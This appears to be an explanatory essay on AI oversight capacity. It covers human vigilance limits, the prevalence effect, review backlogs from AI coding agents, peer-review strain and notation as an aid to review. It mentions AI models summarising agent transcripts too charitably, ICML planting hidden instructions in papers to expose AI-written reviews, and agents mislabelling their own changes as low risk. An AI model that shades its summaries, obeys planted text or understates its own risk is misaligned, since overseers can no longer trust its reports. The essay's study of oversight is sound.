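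METR doesn't say what share of the material people read. The investigators read many of the messages and selected passages from many transcripts. An AI model had picked most of those passages. Models did the great majority of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They searched the full set of transcripts 12 times for particular kinds of behaviour, then wrote reports on what they found.

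Those reports came to well over 1,000 pages. At 400 words a page, one person would need about 28 hours to read them. They were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators had no time to read much of what the models wrote about the full set.

The models also made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The models tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries may have been too charitable. The investigators think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

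Some of the models' work was easy to check by sampling. The transcripts lacked exact times for individual actions, so the investigators had a method built to estimate them, then asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The estimates were off by a few minutes at most. The investigators had no such answers to check against for questions that required understanding, such as why an agent had done something or which events mattered most, and they often had to rely on the models' judgement.

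They say they are less confident in their account than they would be for an incident simple enough to investigate by hand. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. They published on 26 August, more than six weeks after the period they had studied, so their work came too late to stop these agents, but it could help OpenAI decide how to run later ones.

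## Attention during long inspection work

The review times given so far are calculated as if every hour of reading were equally effective. But people looking for rare faults tend to get worse at finding them as a session goes on, and they miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer. The second problem gets worse as AI systems improve and make fewer mistakes.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

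Mackworth had volunteers watch a six-inch pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second, and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. The pointer made 12 double jumps in each half-hour, between 45 seconds and ten minutes apart, so the volunteers had to report about one movement in 150.

According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev calls the early decline drastic and adds that people who took a half-hour break after the first half-hour recovered fully.

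Psychologists call this drop in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, detection stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15.

### Noticing less or reporting less

Suppose an inspector flags 80% of faulty items and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. An hour later, she flags only 69% of the faulty items. She may have become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones, which is a loss of sensitivity. Or she may want stronger evidence before she flags anything, which is a stricter criterion. Signal detection theory separates the two by looking at her false alarms as well as her hits. It measures sensitivity as

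d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. At the start, her d′ is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. If she still flags 5% of sound items an hour later, d′ has dropped to 2.1 and she has lost sensitivity. If she now flags only 2.4% of them, d′ is still 2.5 and only her willingness to report has changed.

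A manager can correct an inspector's strict criterion by asking her to flag doubtful items, but this causes more false alarms and won't restore lost sensitivity.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts a 60-year debate among psychologists over whether the decrement comes from a stricter criterion or lower sensitivity. A review in the 1970s concluded that people consistently adopt a stricter criterion and that their sensitivity usually does not fall. In 1995, See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions from later studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.71.

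Thomson and colleagues objected that people in modern vigilance tasks already raise so few false alarms that a stricter criterion can reduce only the hits. The formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. To test this, they asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words that also included other animals, to provoke mistakes. When they compared responses to the two kinds of animal, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can create a false loss of sensitivity, but they think it goes too far to dismiss every such loss found in vigilance work.

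People may also stop looking for a while. An inspector flags nothing during such a lapse, so her hits and false alarms both fall. When researchers reanalysed one large data set to allow for lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Asking a reviewer to flag more doubtful lines wouldn't help with 40 lines she scrolled through while thinking about something else.

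### Overworked or bored

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that watching for rare signals is hard, stressful work that uses up mental resources faster than people can replace them. If they are right, making a task more demanding should make performance decline more over time, and *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* cites several experiments in which it did. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes one in which accuracy fell further over time when people also had to remember locations.

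The rival explanation is that the work demands too little, so people get bored and their minds wander. *Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* cites a study in which lapses of attention correlated with thoughts unrelated to the task. In another, people's bodies relaxed as their performance declined, which would be surprising if they were straining to keep up.

Experiments with more complicated displays support both sides. Observers who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. But other observers monitored six to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Mackworth's result with breaks doesn't settle the question, because a break should help both tired and bored people.

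Klein and Feltmate think each explanation is partly true and several causes often operate together. Code review could easily involve both, since the logic for splitting a refund between a card and a voucher may overload the engineer, and 800 lines that only rename a variable will probably bore her.

### Doubts about the decrement at work

There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers get worse over time as Mackworth's volunteers did. The pointer's double jump was over in an instant, whereas a wrong comparison sign stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when signals remain in view. The images radiologists read also stay in view, which is why *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes their task from the classic vigilance experiments.

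The experiments may also have caused some of the decline. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, noted that volunteers usually practised briefly with far more signals than they would later see. They would then start the real task expecting too many signals, report too readily, and become stricter as they learned the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. It also fits one industrial inspection study, in which inspectors adjusting their number of reports to the number of faults could explain a substantial fall in correct detections. Someone who has inspected the same product for years already knows how rare defects are and has less adjusting to do.

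Teichner compared the results of 37 studies and found that the loss in detection during a watch was small for stationary signals, such as a spot of light. It was larger for moving signals, which he attributed to tired eyes. He wrote that none of the studies met his original standards. Many had not properly measured how well people could detect the signal before the watch began.

*Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement* lists air traffic control, nuclear power plants, security cameras and baggage screening among the settings where researchers have found that vigilance declines over time. The test of permission prompts in Claude Code is closer to AI oversight, and there too people caught fewer of the planted commands late in a session than early on. They may have grown tired, or they may have learned that the prompts were nearly always harmless, in which case a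 break would not have helped much.

### When faults become rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether people miss more targets when targets are rare, by having volunteers search images in a simulated baggage screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

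One cause is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists miss up to 30% of cancers, and that in more than a third of these misses they never look at the area around the cancer. People also become less willing to report what they see. In a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun, volunteers looked for an oversized disk in rows of six. When fewer rows contained one, hits and false alarms both fell, but sensitivity stayed the same over the session.

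Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Breast cancer screening in North America finds only three or four cancers in every 1,000 women. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 as one set. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in the later session. This is strong evidence because the cancers were the same, though radiologists who can see that cancer is common have good reason to flag doubtful images more readily.

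*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for airport baggage screening. That figure comes from undercover tests at American airports. The testers were trying to get forbidden items through, so the rarity of such items can explain only part of the miss rate.

### What happens as a system improves

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 items from an AI system and misses faults at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers. An early version of the system produces 500 faulty items, and a later version produces ten.

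| | 500 faults | 10 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 465 | 7 |
| Faults missed | 35 | 3 |
| Items read per fault caught | 2.2 | 143 |

The last row is 1 / (p × h), where p is the share of items with a fault and h is the share of faults she catches. Most of the increase comes from faults being rarer. If she still caught 93% of faults, she would read 108 items for each fault she found, and the prevalence effect raises that to 143.

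If each item were a 24-line code change that takes five minutes to review, the reviewer would spend 11 minutes for each problem she caught with the early version and about 12 hours with the later one.

The later version is still much safer, because she misses three faults instead of 35. But the system makes 50 times fewer faults, while the number she misses falls only about twelvefold. False alarms also become a bigger problem. If she wrongly flags 2% of sound items, she will raise about 20 false alarms while catching seven real faults, and the people who follow up her reports may start to ignore them.

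These figures are only a rough guide to code review. Wolfe's volunteers looked for objects they could recognize on sight, while a code reviewer may read a faulty line carefully and still not see what is wrong with it. A more reliable system may also leave mostly subtle faults, which would raise the reviewer's miss rate further.

### Breaks and shorter sessions

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break restored performance, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Klein and Feltmate describe another experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

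Encouragement is less reliable. Some of Mackworth's volunteers watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Their detection rate then rose sharply. But warning another group in advance to be especially alert at a certain point made no difference. The interruption may have helped the first group more than the advice did, and waiting for the call had made their detection worse overall.

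If reviewers tired as quickly as Mackworth's volunteers, most of the decline would come in the first half-hour, so Smart Bear's advice to limit code reviews to 60 to 90 minutes would not prevent much of it. Sessions of 20 or 30 minutes would then be safer, but the engineer would need time at the start of each one to remember where she was.

Rotation lets one inspector rest while another takes over. It suits baggage screening because each bag can be judged on its own, but it suits the refund code less well because the second engineer would have to understand the earlier lines before she could judge the later ones.

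None of these measures makes faults more common. A rested reviewer who expects to find nothing may still stop looking too early.

### Second readers and planted faults

The prevalence effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only a burst of images with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. The failure of forced delays suggests that companies are unlikely to improve reviews by disabling the approve button for a minute.

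Later evidence on second readers is mixed. In the best case, the two readers work separately and their mistakes are unrelated. If each misses 30% of faults, together they miss 9%. Among 1,000 items with ten faults, the second reader would then catch an average of 2.1 faults that the first missed, but would have to read all 1,000 items to do so, or roughly 480 readings for each extra fault.

Airports in many countries show baggage screeners fake threats to keep them alert and to measure their performance. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then identifies it as a test once the screener reports it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below the standard must take remedial training.

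Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T and, after the students answered, showed them where it was. The students then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

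In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. Planting only one of the letters did not improve detection of the other. A third experiment, with 32 students and an eye tracker, planted both letters, one four times as often as the other. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter, but they did not inspect more of each display. A final experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, rather than through the feedback.

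Planted faults have to resemble the real ones. If a colleague hides wrong comparison signs in the refund code, the engineer may get better at spotting those but still miss a refund to an expired voucher. Teams can copy the faults they know about, but a new AI system may make unfamiliar ones. Someone also has to remove every planted fault before the code goes live.

Planting faults also adds a lot of reading. In the first experiment, it raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a set of 1,000 items with ten real faults, a team would have to add 320 faulty items. If detection then improved by 7.6 percentage points, the reviewer would catch less than one extra real fault, or about one for every 420 added readings. The gain could be larger, because targets started at 10% in the experiment rather than 1%, so there was less of a prevalence effect to remove. *Comparing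 Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. A better reason to plant a few faults is to measure how many a reviewer misses.

Becker and colleagues also describe a remedy that eliminated the prevalence effect. Researchers asked people which item looked most like a target, rather than whether a target was present. At an airport, this would produce a suspicious object in every bag. When people then had to decide whether the object was a real target, the effect returned. The remedy might work better for code, because an engineer could name the line in each pull request that is most likely to be wrong and then run a test on it instead of relying on her judgement.

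### A week with the refund code

If the engineer can manage two careful hours a day, her ten-hour review of the refund code will take five working days, or 20 half-hour sessions. If the agent opens one pull request every night, four more will be waiting for her by the fifth day.

Now suppose the agent improves until only one pull request in five contains a serious fault. She would then spend 50 hours reviewing code for each fault it contained. If she missed 30% of the faults, she would catch one about every 71 hours, or every seven weeks at her pace. If she found nothing in a month, she couldn't tell whether the agent had made no serious faults or she had missed them, unless a colleague had planted some for her to find.

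## How far AI output exceeds review capacity

The engineer falls behind because the agent gives her 3,000 lines a night and she can review only 600 in her two careful hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a capacity ratio:

capacity ratio = output that needs review per day / review capacity per day.

Her ratio is 5. Whenever the ratio is above 1, the backlog grows.

Suppose a team has ten reviewers who each review 300 lines an hour for two hours a day. Together they can review 6,000 lines a day. If the team's agents write 15,000 lines a day, output is 2.5 times review capacity and the backlog grows by 9,000 lines a day. After 20 working days, 180,000 lines are waiting, and the reviewers would need 30 more working days to clear them even if the agents stopped. The team would need 25 reviewers to keep up.

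Delays become serious before the ratio reaches 1. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a paper on AI in peer review, models an academic journal as a queue in which

average response time = 1 / (μ − λ),

where λ is the number of papers that arrive each month and μ is the number the reviewers can handle. If they can handle 100, the response time is twice as long with 90 submissions as with 80, and 20 times as long with 99. Papers arrive irregularly, and a journal near its limit has little spare time to catch up after a busy week. The paper calls this a "capacity cliff".

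Submissions to the journal *Management Science* rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025. In the model, the same rise would make a journal working at 80% of capacity take about eight times as long to respond. Real editors would probably avoid some of that delay by having reviewers spend less time on each paper, which in the model makes decisions less accurate.

### Why faster writing gains little

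The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job can save only the time that part used to take. If a part makes up a share p of the job and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Suppose a code change takes six hours to write and four to review and correct. An agent that writes ten times as fast cuts the total from ten hours to 4.6, so the job gets done 2.2 times as fast. Even an agent that wrote instantly would make it only 2.5 times as fast.

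Amdahl's law describes a single job whose parts are done one after another. In a team, some people write changes while others review earlier ones, so the slower stage limits the team's output. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints to AI-assisted software development. The theory holds that speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck does not raise total output. The ten reviewers will pass 6,000 lines a day whether the agents write 15,000 or 150,000.

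That is true only if reviewers read all the code. The same paper quotes figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, even though their reviews took 91% longer. A vendor's own data are weak evidence, but if they are roughly right, slow reviews held these teams back less than the theory predicts. Better data from a single company show how this can happen.

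### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double productivity within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools.

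The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared the change in each one's monthly output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising with further use. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

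The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because more developers were contributing as well. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84% and overtook human review soon after the target was announced. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

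| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by AI | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This fits premise 3, that the pace of understanding depends mainly on the person, because reviewers with twice the load commented in no more reviews. But a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong may also approve without a comment.

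He and colleagues did not measure review hours, but their line counts allow an estimate. The average developer changed 5,246 lines a month before the target and 12,505 in April 2026. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 17 hours to review the first amount and 42 to review the second. If every developer reviewed code for two hours on each of 21 working days, the capacity ratio would have risen from 0.42 to 0.99. Two hours a day is about the most that the median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends on review. The company could therefore have read everything once, with almost no time to spare. One of Newman's interviewees said that time for code review is "not factored into anything".

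The company also had long delays. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took about 66 hours or more from the first saved change to merging or closing. That figure fell in 2026, mainly because more pull requests skipped careful human review. Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically, with an AI review.

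### Merged and not undone

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. Because volume also grew, about five times as many went unmerged. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to be merged as others, once the researchers controlled for author, month and size.

The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The additional bug fixes therefore seem to reflect more activity in general rather than a greater need for repairs.

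These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they provide little evidence about slower damage. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can reverse the change, and a refund sent to an expired voucher might go unnoticed for months. The researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and it may have applied the label more often to safer changes.

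It is also uncertain how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers were not randomly assigned to use it and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers' estimates of the average gain range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level, but these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026.

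Better models could explain part of the increase, but each new release coincided with a rapid rise in use. When the researchers tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The gain was 44% in new repositories and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The company had many new repositories and generous budgets, so its figures are closer to an upper bound than to an average. The doubled review load comes from counting pull requests and reviewers, so it doesn't depend on these estimates.

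### Open-source projects

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for the same problem in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. By the end of the study, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, about the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for pull requests with traces of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

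The gap disappeared when the study weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for most of it. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference between them and everyone else.

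When people do review AI-written code, it may also take more work than human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but AI-written changes at their company took about 20% longer to be merged or closed after the first human review.

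### Journals and conferences

A scholarly journal can't accept a paper just because it passes automated checks, so its editors have to handle extra submissions in other ways. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026. The journal received 42% more papers from January 2024 to November 2025 than in the equivalent period two years earlier.

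They used a program called Pangram to estimate how much of each abstract AI had written. These are the results for papers submitted after the release of ChatGPT:

| AI score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors spared referees most of the papers with the highest AI scores by rejecting those papers themselves. Even after this screening, the 144 that went to referees led to 15 invitations to revise, or one for every 9.6 papers, compared with one for every 4.7 in the group with the lowest scores. A refereed paper with mostly AI-written text was therefore about half as likely to lead to an invitation, and it had taken up an editor's time as well as the referees'.

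AI probably caused less of the growth than Gartenberg and colleagues claim. They attribute nearly all of it to AI because papers with little or no AI text became fewer while the other groups grew, but some authors would have submitted the same paper anyway and only used AI to write it. Submissions were also rising before ChatGPT, with a 20% jump during the COVID-19 pandemic. And when the researchers compared papers by the same authors, the link between AI use and rejection disappeared, so a high AI score may reflect who submits the paper more than what AI does to it.

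Conference submissions have grown even faster. The artificial intelligence conference AAAI received more than 30,000 for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). Submissions to CHI, a conference on how people use computers, grew from 3,182 in 2023 to 6,730 in 2026 (*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*, 2026). CVPR, a computer vision conference, had a smaller rise of 24%, to 16,092 for 2026 (Computer Vision Foundation, *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI*, 2026). The machine-learning conference ICLR looks set to receive more than 60,000 for 2027 (*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, 2026).

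More people have entered AI research and writing tools have improved, so these totals don't show how much of the growth AI caused. Researchers interviewed for *Beyond Detection* (2026) said peer review was already under strain and did not see generative AI as the root cause. Gartenberg and colleagues cite a study that offers a more direct comparison, using three preprint servers, including arXiv, where authors post papers without peer review. Authors who adopted AI posted 36% more papers than those who did not.

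A conference's review capacity could grow along with its submissions if all the new authors also reviewed, but about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions came without an author who would review. If every paper needs four reviews and only four papers in five bring one reviewer each, each reviewer has to write five reviews. New authors may also lack the experience to review well. *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that ACL Rolling Review received roughly 17,000 papers in May, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record.

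ACL Rolling Review, which covers language technology, will send out for review only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. Authors must supply a qualified reviewer or enter a lottery for any spare places. ICLR now allows each author up to 20 papers, or only one if the author has never published at a major conference in the field. Both are limiting papers to match the pace of human review. As a result, a good paper by a newcomer may go unread for reasons unrelated to its quality.

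Some reviewers have kept up by secretly handing the work to AI. The organizers of the machine-learning conference ICML hid instructions in the papers they sent out that would make an AI-written review contain telltale phrases. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, they caught about 2% of authors, who also had to serve as reviewers, and rejected their papers. The blog post *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* recounts that the organizers checked all 800 suspicious reviews by hand, which gave them more to read. AAAI instead used AI openly, giving each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one labelled AI review without replacing any human reviewer. This added a second opinion but didn't reduce the number of reviews people had to write.

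### Which lines should count

The capacity ratio treats every line as equally demanding to review, which is often wrong. The 800 lines in the refund code that only rename a variable count in full, although a tool can check them in seconds. A new colour for the shop's buttons needs little review because anyone can see a mistake and undo it. Good tests also reduce the amount of code people need to read. Counting tokens can be even more misleading, because an agent may produce thousands while trying out ideas it then discards.

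Line counts can also understate the work of review. The engineer may need an hour to find out what depends on one line that sets the largest refund the shop will pay without asking a manager. Likewise, a single sign error invalidated one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

A better measure would add up the hours of review that each change deserves, based on how much harm a fault could do, how unfamiliar the code is, and how easily the change can be reversed. Reviewers are slower and less reliable with code that departs from patterns they know. Whether a change can be reversed depends on its effects as well as on the code. The engineer can restore the old refund code in minutes, but she may never recover money that the new code has already sent to the wrong customers.

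Suppose a tool can verify 6,000 of the team's 15,000 daily lines because they are mechanical edits. Reviewers read ordinary code at 500 lines an hour and risky code at 100. If 500 of the remaining 9,000 lines are risky, the team needs 5 hours for those and 17 for the other 8,500. Its reviewers have 20 hours for this 22-hour workload, so the ratio is 1.1 instead of 2.5. If 3,000 lines are risky, the team needs 42 hours and the ratio is 2.1. A team that doesn't know how much of its output is risky therefore can't tell whether it is slightly short of reviewers or needs twice as many.

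Sorting changes by risk takes time and has to be reliable. If the agent labels its own changes, a mistaken "low risk" label removes the review that might have exposed the mistake. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and keep track of the code people no longer read. A team could test its rules by fully reviewing a random sample of the low-risk changes, as lawyers do with documents they have set aside. Serious faults in that sample would mean the team had left too many changes out of its ratio.

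## Notation, diagrams and interactive tools

A team that can't review everything its agents write can try to make the output easier to understand. The history of notation is the best evidence that this can work. Few medieval Europeans could multiply two large numbers on paper, but a child today can, partly because the child has better numerals.

### The same facts, arranged differently

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, explain how a change of notation can save effort without adding information. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if every inference that is quick and easy from one is just as quick and easy from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally equivalent, but a reader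 sees a peak or a sudden jump much sooner in the graph.

One of their examples is a pulley problem. A rope runs over pulley A. A first weight hangs from the rope's left end, and the right end helps hold up a second weight. Pulley A hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, then under pulley C, and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling, and pulley C is attached to the second weight and helps hold it up. If nothing moves, how much heavier is the second weight than the first?

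Most people will want to draw this pulley system, and everyone Larkin and Simon observed did. The physics is easy. If the first weight is 1, the first rope pulls with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so A pulls down on the second rope with a force of 2. That rope pulls up on both sides of pulley C, for a total force of 4. Adding the 1 from the first rope gives 5.

Larkin and Simon worked through the problem as a simple program would, first with the facts in a list and then with the same facts arranged by location. With the list, the program had to look at 138 items to complete seven steps. The first step alone took 25, because the program had to search the whole list for any other rope holding the first weight. With the facts arranged by location, it looked only at whatever touched the part it was working on, and it never had more than two places to go next. The physics rules were the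 same in both versions, so the difference came entirely from searching less.

A geometry problem in the same paper shows a second way that diagrams save work. The text describes two lines that cross two parallel lines and each other. The task is to prove something about two triangles that the description doesn't mention. Someone who draws the lines sees the triangles at once, but a program working from the text had to construct them, which took most of its work.

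Larkin and Simon calculated these results from a model and did not time anyone. The calculations also assume that the eye finds shapes in a drawing at "essentially zero cost", which guarantees the diagram a large advantage. But the explanation is plausible, and it also applies to subjects that have no physical shape, such as economics. A graph of supply and demand lets a student see that a tax on a product raises its price by less than the tax.

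Code is mostly a list in this sense. The rule that splits a refund may be in one file, the rule about expired vouchers in another and the rounding in a third. The engineer has to remember one while she searches for the others.

### Seventy-three times twenty-seven

Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, begin with the observation that 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. In Hindu-Arabic numerals, it takes four small multiplications:

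70 × 20 + 70 × 7 + 3 × 20 + 3 × 7 = 1,400 + 490 + 60 + 21 = 1,971.

One way to multiply LXXIII by XXVII in Roman numerals is to multiply each of the six symbols in the first number by each of the five in the second. That makes 30 multiplications, such as L × X = D and L × V = CCL. The results contain 32 symbols: two Ds, six Cs, five Ls, ten Xs, three Vs and six Is. The last step is to bundle these, five Is into a V, two Vs into an X and so on, which gives MDCCCCLXXI.

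Zhang and Norman trace the difference to how much of the work the page does. To multiply 70 by 20, a person

1. finds the power of ten in each number (one and one),
2. adds the powers (two),
3. finds the digits (7 and 2),
4. multiplies them (14), and
5. attaches the power to the result (1,400).

In Hindu-Arabic numerals, the position of a digit shows its power of ten, so a person can do the first, second and fifth steps by looking at the page. In ancient Greek numerals, a single letter stands for 300 and doesn't show the three and the hundred separately, so a person has to do all five steps in their head. *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1995) makes this comparison and explains how people combine marks on the page with knowledge in their heads.

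Roman numerals are not worse than Arabic numerals for every task. To add LXXIII and XXVII, a person only has to put the symbols together and group them into larger ones, which in this case gives C. Medieval merchants calculated with counters on a board rather than on paper, and used Roman numerals to record the answer.

For a reviewer, the most important advantage of written calculation over counters may be that it leaves a record of the steps. Moving counters erases the earlier steps, but a second person can look back through written working and go straight to the line that looks wrong. In *Figuring Out*, Danna (2021) lists among the advantages of Hindu-Arabic numerals that people could check a calculation without repeating all of it.

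### Three centuries, thirty years and six years

Fibonacci explained Indo-Arabic numerals to Latin readers in 1202. In *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals*, Danna (2026) traces their later spread through a database of 1,280 texts on practical arithmetic, and estimates that they took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe. Tuscan merchant-bankers adopted them from the late 13th century, when they had more and more currencies to convert. Publication of arithmetic manuals became established in southern and central Europe between about 1475 and 1525, and in the north only after that. The numerals began to appear in private English accounts in the 1590s. Samuel Pepys, the 17th-century diarist, had to take lessons in basic arithmetic after he became a senior official of the English navy.

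During the change from Roman to Hindu-Arabic numerals, some Italian account books used Roman numerals for one currency and Hindu-Arabic for another, and some merchants calculated in the new numerals but wrote the main ledger in the old ones. Easier calculation may have driven the change, but Lengnink and Schlimm write in *Learning and understanding numeral systems* that the exact reasons are still largely unknown.

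Physicists adopted vector notation faster. In 1865, James Clerk Maxwell set out his theory of electricity and magnetism in 20 equations. Eighteen of them came in groups of three, one for each direction in space. Vector notation writes each group as a single equation. For example,

∇ × E = −∂B/∂t

says how a changing magnetic field B produces an electric field E in all three directions at once. Written out, the first of the three equations it replaces is

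∂E_z/∂y − ∂E_y/∂z = −∂B_x/∂t.

Vector notation alone reduces Maxwell's 20 equations to eight, not to four as textbooks often say. Oliver Heaviside reached four in the 1880s by also removing some of Maxwell's quantities and treating the properties of materials separately, so part of the gain came from reorganizing the theory. Heaviside and Josiah Willard Gibbs developed the notation independently. Supporters of quaternions, a rival system, opposed it through the 1890s, and it became standard early in the next century, after roughly 30 years.

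Feynman diagrams, drawings that help physicists calculate how particles interact, spread in about six years. *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (Kaiser, 2005) describes what these calculations were like without them. Two electrons repel each other by exchanging photons, the particles of light. To find the chance that they scatter, a physicist adds up every way the exchange could happen. Each extra photon makes a contribution roughly 137 times smaller, so the first few terms should be enough. But when a student of Werner Heisenberg's tried to include just the second round of terms in the 1930s, he found hundreds, with individual terms running to four or five lines of algebra. It was easy to confuse two terms or leave one out.

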